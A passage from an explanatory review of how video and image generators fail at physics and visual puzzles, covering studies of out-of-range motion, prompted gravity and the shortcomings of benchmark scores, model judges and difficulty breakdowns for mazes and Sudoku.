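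To see what the models were doing instead, Kang and colleagues left gaps in the training data. One model was trained only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to generate later frames in which the ball sped up or slowed down until it resembled one of the two groups, even though every ball in the training videos moved at a constant speed.

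In another test, models trained only on videos of fast balls had to continue videos of slow ones. If the training balls all moved to the right, the slow ball sped up. If the training set also included mirror-image videos, the slow ball sometimes turned round and went left. The researchers interpret this as imitation of the closest training example. That's reasonable, but "closest" can't mean closest in velocity. A ball moving right at speed 1 is nearer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so a model that matched velocities would never reverse the ball.

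The researchers investigated this similarity by making two attributes conflict. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape straight after the opening frames, so a blue ball became a blue square and a red square became a red ball. Comparisons of other pairs of attributes showed that the model was most likely to keep colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape. One possible explanation is the denoising loss, since changing a ball's colour alters every pixel in it, while changing it into a square of similar size alters only the corners. The order might be different for closer colours, such as two similar shades of red.

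These models did more than look up whole videos. When the gap in the training speeds was narrow, they filled it in correctly. They also learned to combine familiar parts. In a harder set of videos, a red ball shared the scene with four of eight kinds of object, which fell and collided. Human raters judged 67% of videos of unseen combinations physically implausible for a model trained on 6 combinations, compared with 18% for 30 combinations and 10% for 60. The training data also grew from 600,000 clips to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more variety from that of more video.

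The out-of-range failure resembles the stars and moons case. Within the training range, "keep going at the speed shown" and "move like the most similar training ball" give nearly the same videos, and therefore nearly the same loss. A person would extend the first rule to new speeds, but nothing in the training videos requires a model to do so. A commercial generator is trained on far more data than these models were, so fewer requests fall outside what its training covered. The experiments can't establish how often it copies in the same way.

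### Asking for a different gravity

In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted three open video models, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, to generate videos under different physical conditions. For example, they supplied a picture of a disk and a prompt describing the strength of gravity, then tracked the disk in the generated video and calculated the gravity that would explain its fall. The same method recovered the correct values almost exactly from simulator videos.

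The wrong values fitted neither of the two explanations tested. One was that a model drifts back to a single default, such as Earth's gravity. The other was that it follows the request within the familiar range and stays at the edge of that range when the request goes beyond it. In the clearest case, CogVideoX, the value depended on the seed, the number that fixes the random starting noise. With one seed, the disk fell as if gravity were about 11.4 m/s², whether the prompt asked for 5, 7, 9.8, 12 or 15. With another, it was always about 7.1. Averaging the two would give 9.25, close to Earth's gravity, and would wrongly suggest a single default that neither seed produced.

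This rules out one version of the nearest-case explanation, in which the requested number determines which case the model imitates. Another version remains possible, in which the starting noise determines which familiar motion the model produces and the number in the prompt hardly matters. Captions rarely give gravity in metres per second squared, so training does little to teach a model what such a number means. In a smaller test on DynamiCrafter, the researchers conveyed the motion through two frames instead of text, and the model still didn't follow it.

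The evidence is limited. For 10 of the 18 combinations of model and physical quantity, none of the videos had motion clean enough to measure, in some cases because the clips were too short. The other eight had enough data to test the two explanations, and the seed clearly determined the result in five of them. The scenes were also plain synthetic drawings, unlike most training videos, and two of the models already had newer versions.

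In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as MiniMax-H3 and Cosmos3-Nano, on more realistic scenes with several household objects. They gave each model an opening image and a prompt with values for gravity, friction and speed. To find the values in the resulting video, they reran a simulation of the scene with different settings until its motion matched the video's.

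Videos from the simulator gave errors of 1.1% to 3.6% by this method. The lowest model errors were 73.5% for gravity, 68.7% for friction and 53.5% for speed. Requested and measured gravity were almost unrelated in the models' videos, with rank correlations from −0.13 to +0.16, compared with +0.77 for the simulator's. When the prompt asked for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², MiniMax-H3 produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s². The Moon prompt is a mild case of an instruction contradicting the familiar picture, which a later section covers.

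Li and colleagues also tested pairs of videos on either side of a tipping point. In one scene, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf and a slow one doesn't. As with the paired pictures in visual question answering, a model that gives the same outcome every time can't get a complete pair right. Random guessing would get about 25% of pairs right. MiniMax-H3 was right on 67% to 70% of individual outcomes near a tipping point but on only 19% to 23% of pairs. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B was the only one of the ten models to beat 25% on pairs, scoring 31% and 42% under two prompt formats.

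Those prompts even described the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the question of whether a generated apple falls because the model has captured the scene's dynamics or because the prompt mentions falling. When Li and colleagues used a format that gave the physical values without describing the outcome, no model got more than 12% of the pairs right. This suggests that the description accounted for some of the earlier success, although the formats also differed in other ways.

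Results often had the right outcome but the wrong physics. Of 2,385 results that the researchers could check for both outcome and gravity, 929 had the correct outcome despite a large error in gravity, while 48 had the wrong outcome without a large error in gravity. An outcome can be correct even when gravity is wrong because, for example, a can will hit the floor under many different strengths of gravity. This fits the survey *World Models* (2026), which concludes that video generators capture patterns that accompany physical behaviour, such as objects usually falling down, without treating physical laws as constraints.

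Training can reduce these errors. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, on simulated videos with varied physical values. On four types of interaction they had left out of the training, its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the prompt and version, and its speed error fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. These interactions used familiar objects and parameter ranges, so the test is closer to the recombination in Kang and colleagues' experiments than to a test outside the training range. Still, a model with a fixed inability to respond to physical values couldn't have improved this much. Training on mazes brings similar gains, as later sections describe.

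### Why a generative classifier may avoid the same trap

Generators can make unusually robust classifiers, which is surprising if they rely this much on familiar patterns. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns to predict the label from the picture, while a generative classifier learns to model the picture given the label. To classify a photo with a diffusion model, the system adds noise to the photo, tries to remove the noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the lowest denoising error.

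*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* compares the two kinds of classifier on five datasets that contain misleading cues. One of them, CelebA, has so few blond men that a classifier trained to identify blond hair can use gender as a shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the hardest group or on data from new sources. The middle column is the best result among the ordinary classifier and three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

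| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The gains range from huge to tiny. On CivilComments the generative classifier also did worse on ordinary test data, at 79.8% against 90.6%.

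Once a discriminative classifier can label most photos correctly from gender, its loss on them is nearly zero, so it learns little about hair from them. The proposed explanation is that a generative model keeps learning from these photos because it has to account for the whole input. Measurements on CivilComments support this explanation. The discriminative model's training signal from typical examples soon faded, while the generative model's persisted.

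Modelling the whole input isn't enough by itself, however. When the researchers trained a discriminative text classifier to also model the text without its label, its accuracy on the hardest group barely changed (35.4%, compared with 35.7%). The benefit came from modelling the text given the label.

A toy experiment shows that generative classifiers rely most on whichever feature is most consistent, which isn't always the intended one. The data had a core feature that separated the two classes almost perfectly and a misleading one that agreed with the label 90% of the time. A simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the misleading feature after only 16 examples, while a discriminative one needed thousands to stop relying on it heavily. But when the core feature was made much noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data.

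This helps reconcile the two sets of results. In CelebA, some training photos do show blond men, so hair predicts the label more consistently than gender does. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, no training video showed a ball outside the usual range of speeds, so the law of motion fit the training data no more consistently than imitation of similar cases did.

A generator also has a different task from a classifier, which only has to decide which label better fits a finished picture, with the hair already in it. Errors that are the same for every label cancel out in classification. A generator has to produce the part that the rule determines, and small errors remain visible. In tic-tac-toe, accounting for the whole picture mostly means copying the board, which a model can do without learning why the new X belongs in one square. The shortcut there goes from the instruction to the output,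 as it did in the sound-generating model that followed an object's appearance instead of the event. Guidance, which is not used when the system only compares denoising errors, may add to the problem.

A model could therefore classify the right move correctly but fail to generate it on the same puzzle. This could be tested by giving the model two finished boards, one with the right move and one with a wrong move, and comparing its denoising errors. If the error were consistently lower on the right board, even in puzzles where the centre is the wrong move, that would suggest the model had learned something about winning that didn't show in its drawings.

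## How can a picture earn a high score without solving the task?

Benchmarks for image editors usually grade picture quality and whether the background is preserved, as well as the answer, because a solved maze is little use if the editor has also redrawn the walls. If the benchmark averages these grades, a model can earn a respectable total by producing a neat picture with the background intact and the puzzle unsolved.

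### Four measures and their average

ViGoR-Bench, which Han and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, has 918 items of 20 types. Some are physical tasks, such as sorting rubbish into the right bins. Others need school knowledge, such as how tectonic plates move, and the rest are puzzles or mathematics, including Sudoku, jigsaws and mazes. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives each final picture four pass/fail verdicts. Two of them, rule obedience and reasoning success (whether the task is solved), are described in the first section. The other two are background consistency (another name for state preservation) and visual quality.

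The score for each measure is the percentage of pictures that pass, and the overall score is the plain average of the four. These are some of the results for mazes:

| Model | Background | Rules | Quality | Solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 93 | 50 | 98 | 11 | 63.0 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 96 | 23 | 98 | 5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, fine-tuned on mazes | 63 | 52 | 46 | 43 | 51.0 |
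| Nano Banana | 38 | 37 | 96 | 3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 66 | 3 | 74 | 2 | 36.3 |

GPT-Image-1 solves only one in twenty mazes but averages 55.5, because background and quality supply 48.5 of those points. Someone who saw only the average might think that it solves about half the mazes.

The four off-the-shelf models rank in the same order by average score and by mazes solved, but the gaps between them differ. Nano Banana Pro's average is only 14% higher than GPT-Image-1's, although it solves more than twice as many mazes. The difference in mazes solved may be only a handful, since each task type has about 46 items on average. The fine-tuned Qwen model solves almost four times as many mazes as Nano Banana Pro but ranks third by average score because its pictures are messier. A later section describes how Han and colleagues trained it.

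The full benchmark has similar reversals without any fine-tuning. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 solves 19.9% of all items and GPT-Image-1 solves 13.4%, yet GPT-Image-1 has the higher average score, 46.9 against 41.5. Among the five video generators, Kling 1.6 has the highest average score, 30.0, and Sora 2 Pro has the lowest, 17.8. Yet Sora 2 Pro solves the most items of the five, 10.1%, while Kling solves 1.6%.

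A useful check on any composite score is to work out what a model would get for doing nothing. An editor that returned every input picture unchanged should always pass on background and quality and always fail on the other two measures, for an average of 50. In ViGoR's main results, 26 of the 29 entries score below 50, so this editor would rank fourth.

The background is worth measuring because an editor that solves the maze but moves the exit hasn't done what the user asked. But averaging the scores lets a good background make up for a wrong answer. Counting only the pictures that pass all four checks would avoid this. That share can't be higher than the lowest of the four scores, so for GPT-Image-1 on mazes it is at most 5%. Han and colleagues publish all four measures, so readers can make this correction themselves.

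The models in the maze table date from 2025, and newer ones do better on some puzzles. *GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,005 visual puzzles. Seedream 5.0 Pro scores 96.15 out of 100 on its 4×4 Sudoku puzzles but 10.67 on puzzles that require moving matchsticks to correct an equation. Its overall score, which gives equal weight to 12 kinds of puzzle, is 40.57, the best of the three generators tested.

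### Good video, wrong outcome

Video benchmarks show the same gap between appearance and rule-following. *RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten video generators on 622 items, each with a checklist of about ten questions. OpenAI's o3 model acts as the judge and rates each video on every question as good (100), medium (50) or bad (0).

The questions cover instruction following, visual consistency, visual fidelity and rule coherence. One prompt asks for a video of someone adding water to the left arm of a U-shaped tube. Instruction following is about whether the water goes into the left arm, while rule coherence is about whether the levels in the two arms end up equal, which the prompt doesn't mention.

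Veo 3.1, a model from late 2025, had the best average, 70.24. It scored 86.72 for visual fidelity and 76.68 for consistency, but 48.87 for rule coherence. The gap was widest on games such as chess. Sora 2 had the best rule coherence there, at only 19.97, but scored 88.18 for visual fidelity. Its average for games was 54.92, which could suggest mediocre play even though the model usually gets the move wrong.

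A model rated "medium" on every question would get a rule coherence score of 50, so Veo's 48.87 doesn't mean that it followed the rules in 49% of its videos. The games were also harder because they all started from a picture. Across the whole benchmark, models averaged 65.55 on items with only a text prompt and 48.56 on items that also had a picture.

A low rule coherence score also doesn't always mean that the model failed to predict the outcome. When He and colleagues rewrote the prompts to describe the expected result, Sora 2's rule coherence on hypothetical scenarios rose from 41.35 to 63.35, so some of the original failures were failures of prediction. But the videos still lost more than a third of the marks when the prompt contained the answer.

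### Realism and physics

RULER-Bench uses a model to judge both appearance and rules, while the Physics-IQ benchmark measures physics by comparing generated videos with real ones. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, and has to produce the next five seconds.

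A program then marks which pixels change from frame to frame in the real and generated videos. Three of the four measures compare this movement. The first compares where things moved, the second where and when they moved, and the third where and how much they moved. Each divides the overlap in movement between the two videos by the total area where either video shows movement. The fourth compares the pixels directly. The combined score is scaled so that 100 is the level of agreement between two real recordings of the same experiment.

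The best of the 2024 models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 for physics. OpenAI's original Sora had the lowest score, 10.0, even though its videos were the most realistic. The researchers measured realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asking it to pick the generated one. It was right 86.9% of the time for one version of Lumiere, another Google model, but only 55.6% for Sora, where guessing would give 50%.

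In one example, a lit match should go out when someone lowers it into a glass of water. In Runway Gen 3's video, a candle appears as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it. Every frame looks fine by itself. A match next to a candle is a familiar visual pattern, which may explain the candle, although one video can't establish that.

Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics across the eight model versions they tested. With eight data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora also lost marks for cuts and camera movements, despite being prompted to avoid them. The researchers expected Sora's score to rise substantially if a later version kept the camera still.

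An audit of the benchmark, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The team, which includes two of the benchmark's original researchers, found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate how fast. In 59 videos, the scoring program also counted movement unrelated to the physics, such as the turning of a motorised platform.

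Rädsch and colleagues corrected both problems and changed how the score combines its measures, then compared the old and new versions on six newer models. Clearer prompts reduced Sora 2's unwanted camera movement and raised its score more than any other model's. Removing the irrelevant movement lowered every model's score, with Wan 2.2's falling the most. With all the corrections, Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Some of its lead had apparently come from matching movements that weren't part of the experiment.

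Physics scores have risen since 2024. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports a score of 45.6 on the original scale for a fine-tuned model that continues a video clip. VideoPoet scored 29.5 in the same format. The newer model's score is still less than halfway to the level of agreement between two real recordings.

### Grading the last frame or the whole video

A video can break a rule halfway through and still end with the right picture. For example, if a toy car drives through a maze without leaving a trail, the last frame shows it at the exit whether it followed the corridors or went through a wall. For some items, *RISE-Video* (2026) gives the judge only the last frame and a reference picture. From those two pictures, a judge can't tell whether the car went through a wall.

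*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The benchmark, also titled *Beyond the Last Frame*, supplied the tic-tac-toe video prompt in the first section. The researchers chose 50 tasks in which the process matters and generated one video per task with each of two models. Veo 3.1 was right on 66% of tasks and Sora 2 on 70% when judged by the last frame, but only 30% and 24% when judged by the whole video. More than half of the videos that appeared correct contained an error earlier on.

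The researchers picked those tasks to expose the problem, so the rates on their full 309-item benchmark are more informative. On that benchmark, a video counts as reaching the goal if at least one sampled frame shows the required result, and as following the rules if every sampled frame obeys them.

| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it but broke a rule | Reached it and kept the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
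| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 35.8% | 20.3% |
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.7% | 23.3% |

Veo 3.1 outscores Sora 2 when only reaching the goal counts, but it falls behind when following the rules counts too, because about 64% of its apparent successes broke a rule, compared with 50% of Sora's.

Not all of these violations are shortcuts. Some videos changed the background or added an object unrelated to the task. Others reached the right answer and then changed it. A checkmate takes only a second or two to play, but the generators produce clips of a fixed length and often keep changing the board after the move. Grading only the last frame would mark such a video wrong, so this method can be too harsh as well as too lenient.

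The models might also have broken rules because the prompts didn't state them. When Li and colleagues added the rules to the prompts, Veo's score for reaching the goal within the rules rose only from 20.3% to 22.7%. The gain was larger on mazes, board games and Sudoku, from 20.0% to 31.3%, so unstated rules explain some of the failures there.

The result also depends on how many frames the judge checks. At the lowest sampling rate, one frame every two seconds, Veo scored 28.2% and Sora 2 scored 28.0%. At the highest, two frames per second, Veo fell to 15.4% because the judge caught more of the brief violations, while Sora 2 fell to 21.9%. A process score is therefore hard to interpret without its sampling rate.

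He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, use a finer search. Their judge first looks at four frames per second, then examines suspicious moments at eight. They also combine the grades differently, by multiplying progress towards the goal by a score for keeping the rules:

**final score = completeness × rule score**

A video in which nothing moves follows nearly every rule but makes no progress. If its rule score is 1 and its completeness is 0, the average would be 0.5, but the product is 0. A car that jumps straight to the exit scores high on completeness, but multiplying by its low rule score removes most of that credit.

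On VGI-Bench, which also has results for newer video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0, ahead of MiniMax-H3 with 44.4 and Kling 3.0 with 44.0. Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. On the puzzle tasks alone, MiniMax-H3 led with 50.6. The scores include some credit for partial progress, so they aren't percentages of tasks solved. They also aren't comparable with ViGoR's scores, because He and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one leading model could solve and at least one could not. Still, a model can't reach 51 on this scale by producing only attractive, static videos.

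### When the grader makes mistakes

All of the benchmarks above except Physics-IQ depend heavily on model judges, which can make mistakes. To test ViGoR's judge, Han and colleagues had three human experts grade 1,080 final pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts on 78.6% of the verdicts when it was given a reference answer, and on 70.5% when it wasn't. Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out the solution itself and may accept a plausible wrong one.

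Even with the reference, about one verdict in five differed from the experts'. This matters most when few pictures are correct. Suppose that a model really solves 5% of mazes and that the judge is wrong 10% of the time, on good and bad pictures alike. It passes 90% of the 5% that are right and 10% of the 95% that are wrong:

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%

The reported success rate would be almost three times the true one, and most of the mazes counted as solved would not be. The 10% is hypothetical, and ViGoR's agreement figure pools all four measures, so nobody can correct its maze scores this way. But the example shows why small differences between low scores deserve little trust.

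GenPuzzle offers the clearest comparison of judges. Zhao and colleagues graded the pictures from three generators by hand, then gave three model judges the same pictures, the reference solutions and detailed marking instructions. All three judges were too generous on average:

| Judge | Average overrating, in points out of 100 | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.78 | 0.912 |
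| GPT-5.5 | 3.52 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-VL | 18.95 | 0.435 |

The human graders gave the three generators an average score of about 31, so Qwen3-VL would have given them about 50. That error is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst generators. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers chose as their judge, ranked the generators in the same order as the human graders but scored each about three points too high.

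A judge that works on one benchmark may not work on another. On RULER-Bench, o3 agreed with people on 85% of 813 checklist questions, while eight other models ranged from 67% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 80%. On VGI-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUC of 0.478 against human judgments, no better than chance, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.803. The marking instructions can matter as much as the model. VIPER's judge, GPT-5, agreed with human experts about 60% of the time without a detailed rubric and generally over 90% with one.

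Automated scores can also hide real differences between models. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's video and robotics models, compares several text-to-video generators on the same prompts. Their scores spanned about 10 points in human evaluation and about 4 points on a comparable automated measure.

Puzzles are hard for model judges to score because the deciding detail is often tiny. A maze path may cross a wall at one thin line, or a single matchstick may turn a 5 into a 6. Zhao and colleagues say their judge may misread details such as thin paths and small symbols, and they send unclear cases to a person. For Sudoku and nonograms, they use a program to check the rules, much as TACIT does, so a tidy Sudoku grid with a repeated digit earns nothing.

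## What does breaking a score down by difficulty show?

Suppose that two models each solve 60 of the same 100 mazes. A difficulty breakdown gives the score separately for each level of something the testers control, which here is the size of the grid. In this hypothetical example, the two models turn out to be very different:

| Grid size | Mazes | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|---|
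| 3×3 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 2 (20%) |
| 4×4 | 15 | 12 (80%) | 3 (20%) |
| 5×5 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 (100%) |
| 6×6 | 15 | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) |
| 7×7 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Model A gets worse as the mazes grow. Model B is perfect at 5×5 and poor at every other size, including 3×3, which should be easier. It scores 60% overall only because half of the mazes are 5×5. If each size counted equally, Model A would still score 60%, but Model B would score 36%.

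### What each explanation predicts

Consider first a model that applies the rule but sometimes slips. If it gets each step right with probability q, and the slips are independent, then its chance of completing a puzzle with L steps is

**success = q^L**

If q, the chance of getting each step right, is 98%, the model completes 82% of 10-step puzzles, 36% of 50-step puzzles and 13% of 100-step puzzles. Success falls as the puzzles get longer, without a sudden change at any particular size. A tester can estimate q from small puzzles, use it to predict the score on large ones, and check the prediction.

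A model that reproduces a familiar visual pattern should do best on puzzles of a size common in its training data, and worse on both smaller and larger ones. The drop on smaller puzzles is the useful clue, because slips alone can't make a shorter puzzle harder. But if the familiar size is the smallest in the test, accuracy only falls as the puzzles get larger, and that clue is missing.

On multiple-choice questions, guessing gives the same expected accuracy at every difficulty. When the model has to draw the answer, guessing succeeds less often as the puzzle grows. If the correct path through a maze passes k junctions with two ways forward, a model that picks at random succeeds with probability 0.5^k, which is 50% for one junction, 12.5% for three and 1.6% for six. This is the same formula with q = 0.5, so guessing and careless rule-following produce curves of the same shape that differ in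 steepness.

Some shortcuts also make scores fall smoothly as mazes get harder. A model that draws a fairly direct route from start to exit, stepping around the nearest walls, would solve many small mazes and few large ones. A smooth decline is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the rule, since nearly every explanation predicts one. A dip in scores on the easiest mazes is more informative.

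### Mazes, jigsaws and Sudoku

Han and colleagues avoid the problem of composite scores by plotting reasoning success against grid size for three kinds of puzzle in ViGoR-Bench. On mazes and jigsaws, success falls sharply and steadily as the grid grows. On Sudoku, success peaks at intermediate sizes and is lower on smaller and larger grids. They hypothesize that standard Sudoku sizes are over-represented in the training data.

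The Sudoku curve looks like Model B's, but the puzzle itself changes with size, which could explain the curve instead. A 4×4 Sudoku has 2×2 boxes in which no digit may repeat, and a 6×6 Sudoku has 2×3 boxes. The instructions to ViGoR's judge also mention 2×2 and 7×7 grids. Because seven is prime, a 7×7 grid can be divided into seven equal rectangles only along whole rows or whole columns, which adds nothing to the row and column rules. The same is true of a 2×2 grid. The smallest and largest sizes therefore lack proper boxes, although the instruction tells the model to fill them correctly. A model might do badly at those sizes because the task is odd, even if it handles ordinary Sudoku rules well.

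The jigsaw curve is ambiguous too. A 2×2 jigsaw has 24 possible arrangements and a 3×3 one has 362,880, so a model that moves tiles has far more ways to go wrong on the larger puzzle. But an image generator could recognise the scrambled picture and repaint it without working out where each tile belongs. Large tiles leave more of the picture recognisable, so this shortcut would also work best on grids with few tiles.

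### How much can 50 puzzles show?

A breakdown divides the test items into smaller groups, so each point on the curve is less certain than the overall score. For a success rate p measured on n items, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

**p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

If a model solves 20 of 50 puzzles at one difficulty level, its measured success rate is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 14 percentage points. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. If two levels have 50 puzzles each and success rates near 50%, the gap between them has to be about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

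This formula fails when a model solves nothing, because it gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the true success rates that would make zero out of 50 unlikely. A model with a true rate of 5.8% would fail all 50 about one time in twenty (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05), so zero out of 50 suggests a true rate below about 6%.

ViGoR has fewer puzzles per level than this. It averages about 46 items per task type, and its mazes come in six sizes from 2×2 to 7×7. If mazes have the average number of items, there are about eight per size. The published maze scores are all whole percentages, which would fit a set of 100 mazes, but that would still be only about 17 per size. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the margin of error is 35 points with eight mazes and 24 points with 17.

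Even with so few puzzles, a drop from solving nearly all of them to solving almost none would be convincing, but a modest peak at middle difficulty would not. Seeing the same peak in several models helps somewhat, although they all attempt the same few puzzles, so one unusually hard puzzle would lower every model's score at the same difficulty.

### Flat curves and grading floors

GenPuzzle has three levels of maze, which differ in path length, branching and the amount of planning required. The scores that Zhao and colleagues report hardly change from one level to the next:

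| Maze level | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana 2.0 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 33.33 | 29.68 | 29.68 |
| Intermediate | 31.77 | 31.77 | 30.21 |
| Advanced | 28.64 | 29.16 | 28.64 |

The marking scheme suggests that similar scores across levels don't mean the models are equally good at easy and hard mazes. The judge gives each picture 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, which convert to scores of 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100, and each level has 64 mazes. Converting Seedream's scores back to points gives 64 on the beginner mazes, 61 on the intermediate ones and 55 on the advanced ones, out of a possible 192 at each level. All nine totals in the table are between 55 and 64.

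The simplest explanation is that nearly every picture earned exactly one point and the models solved few mazes or none. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't explain what earns one point on a maze. A mixture of scores could also total 64, such as 21 perfect solutions, one picture with a single point and 42 with none, but such a mixture would be unlikely to give almost the same total for three models at three levels of difficulty.

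If the simple explanation is right, the grading has a floor at about 33, and the flat curve gives no information about planning. Publishing the number of pictures that earned each mark would show whether that explanation is right.

*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) grades more strictly. Its 300 Sudoku puzzles use 4×4 and 9×9 grids, and the number of clues sets the difficulty. A program reads the digits in the output, and a solution counts only if it leaves the clues unchanged, breaks no rule and fills the whole grid. The video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.2 all scored 0.00%. The best image generator, Nano Banana, scored 8.6%. Breaking down the video generators' scores by difficulty would show zero at every level, so it couldn't distinguish a model that guesses from one that applies the rules but draws illegible digits. Gemini 3 Flash solved 65.5% of the puzzles in text, so they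 weren't impossible for AI systems.

A judge's mistakes can inflate a low score, and they could also make a flat score appear to change with difficulty. If a generator failed all 50 easy Sudokus and all 50 hard ones, but a model judge wrongly passed two of the easy ones and four of the hard ones, the generator would appear to score 4% and 8%. Somebody might then mistakenly attribute the difference to the hard puzzles looking more like the training data.

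Levels aren't comparable between benchmarks, even when the checking is exact. Sora 2 scored zero on MMGR's 240 mazes, some as small as 3×3. It solved 40% of the square mazes on another benchmark that also checks the drawing with a program. The prompt, the drawing style and the strictness of the checks can evidently matter as much as the maze.

### Changing the shape instead of the size

That other benchmark comes from Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Video*. They generated 50 square, 50 hexagonal and 50 circular mazes and asked Sora 2 to draw a red path between two red dots in each. A solution counted as correct if the last frame had a continuous red line between the dots and no red pixel overlapped a wall in the original picture.

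Sora 2 solved 20 of the square mazes and none of the others. By the calculation above, its true success rate is probably between 26% and 54% on square mazes and below 6% on each of the other shapes, so chance can't explain the gap. The rule is the same for all three shapes, and the most obvious difference is that square mazes are far more common in puzzle books and on websites. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Nano Banana, which did at least as well as Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones.

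Familiarity is only one possible explanation. Hexagonal and circular mazes might be harder to solve or draw, even for a model that had never seen a maze. A strict pixel check adds to this concern, because one misplaced pixel on a curved wall is enough to fail. On a smaller sample of 50 mazes, Tong and colleagues found that none of the other models they tried, including Veo 3.1 and Nano Banana Pro, solved a maze of any shape.

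Veo 3 did much better in the experiments by Wiedemer and colleagues. They asked for a video of a red circle sliding along a maze's white corridors to a green circle, and a program checked the route. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes at least once in ten tries, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

Allowing ten tries makes these figures hard to compare with Sora 2's. If every maze were equally hard and the tries were independent, a 14% success rate per try would produce the 78% score, since 1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 78%. At the other extreme, Veo 3 might have solved 78% of the mazes on every try and the rest on none, so its average success rate on a single try could be anywhere from 14% to 78%. Extra tries also change the shape of a difficulty curve, because they help most at maze sizes where the model succeeds occasionally.

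Wiedemer and colleagues also gave the mazes to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as grids of text characters. It beat Veo 3 on small mazes but fell behind on 9×9 ones, and it generally struggled when given the mazes as pictures. How quickly mazes get harder with size therefore depends on the format a model works in, so grid size is only a rough measure of difficulty.

### Training on one size and testing on others

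With commercial models, nobody outside the company knows which sizes and shapes were common in training. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models*, got around this by training open models themselves. Their benchmark, AMAZE, has mazes in 14 sizes from 3×3 to 16×16 and four shapes (square, triangular, hexagonal and circular), with 50 mazes for each combination. A program compares the cells that the model coloured with those on the correct path. It then subtracts the share of wrongly coloured cells from the share of the path that the model covered:

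**pass = max(0, coverage − violation)**

A perfect path scores 1. Human judges agreed with the program's verdicts 98% of the time.

GPT-Image-1 scored highest among the models without extra training, at 5.4%. Each maze size makes up one-fourteenth, or 7.1%, of the test, so a model could reach 5.4% by solving only three-quarters of the 3×3 mazes. Results this low show little about how success changes with size.

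AMAZE also includes a type of puzzle in which the model has to place one queen in each row, column and coloured region of a board, with no two queens touching, even diagonally. The test has 50 of these puzzles at each of seven sizes, from 4×4 to 10×10. After Zhou and colleagues trained Bagel on 4×4 boards, it scored 14.29% on the whole test, or one-seventh. The model solved all of the 4×4 puzzles but did not generalise to larger ones, so it is a real example of Model B.

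Only two arrangements of queens on a 4×4 board satisfy the rules about rows, columns and touching. In one, the queens are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 from top to bottom, and the other is its mirror image. A 5×5 board has 14 such arrangements, a 7×7 board has 646 and a 10×10 board has 479,306. Bagel could therefore have solved every 4×4 puzzle by learning the two arrangements and choosing the one that matched the coloured regions. When trained on 7×7 boards instead, the model had some success at other sizes.

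Mazes gave a different result. After training only on 3×3 hexagonal mazes, Bagel had some success on much larger ones, up to 16×16. It also scored on shapes it had not seen in training. Over five tries per maze, and averaged over all sizes, the results were:

| Maze shape | Score |
|---|---|
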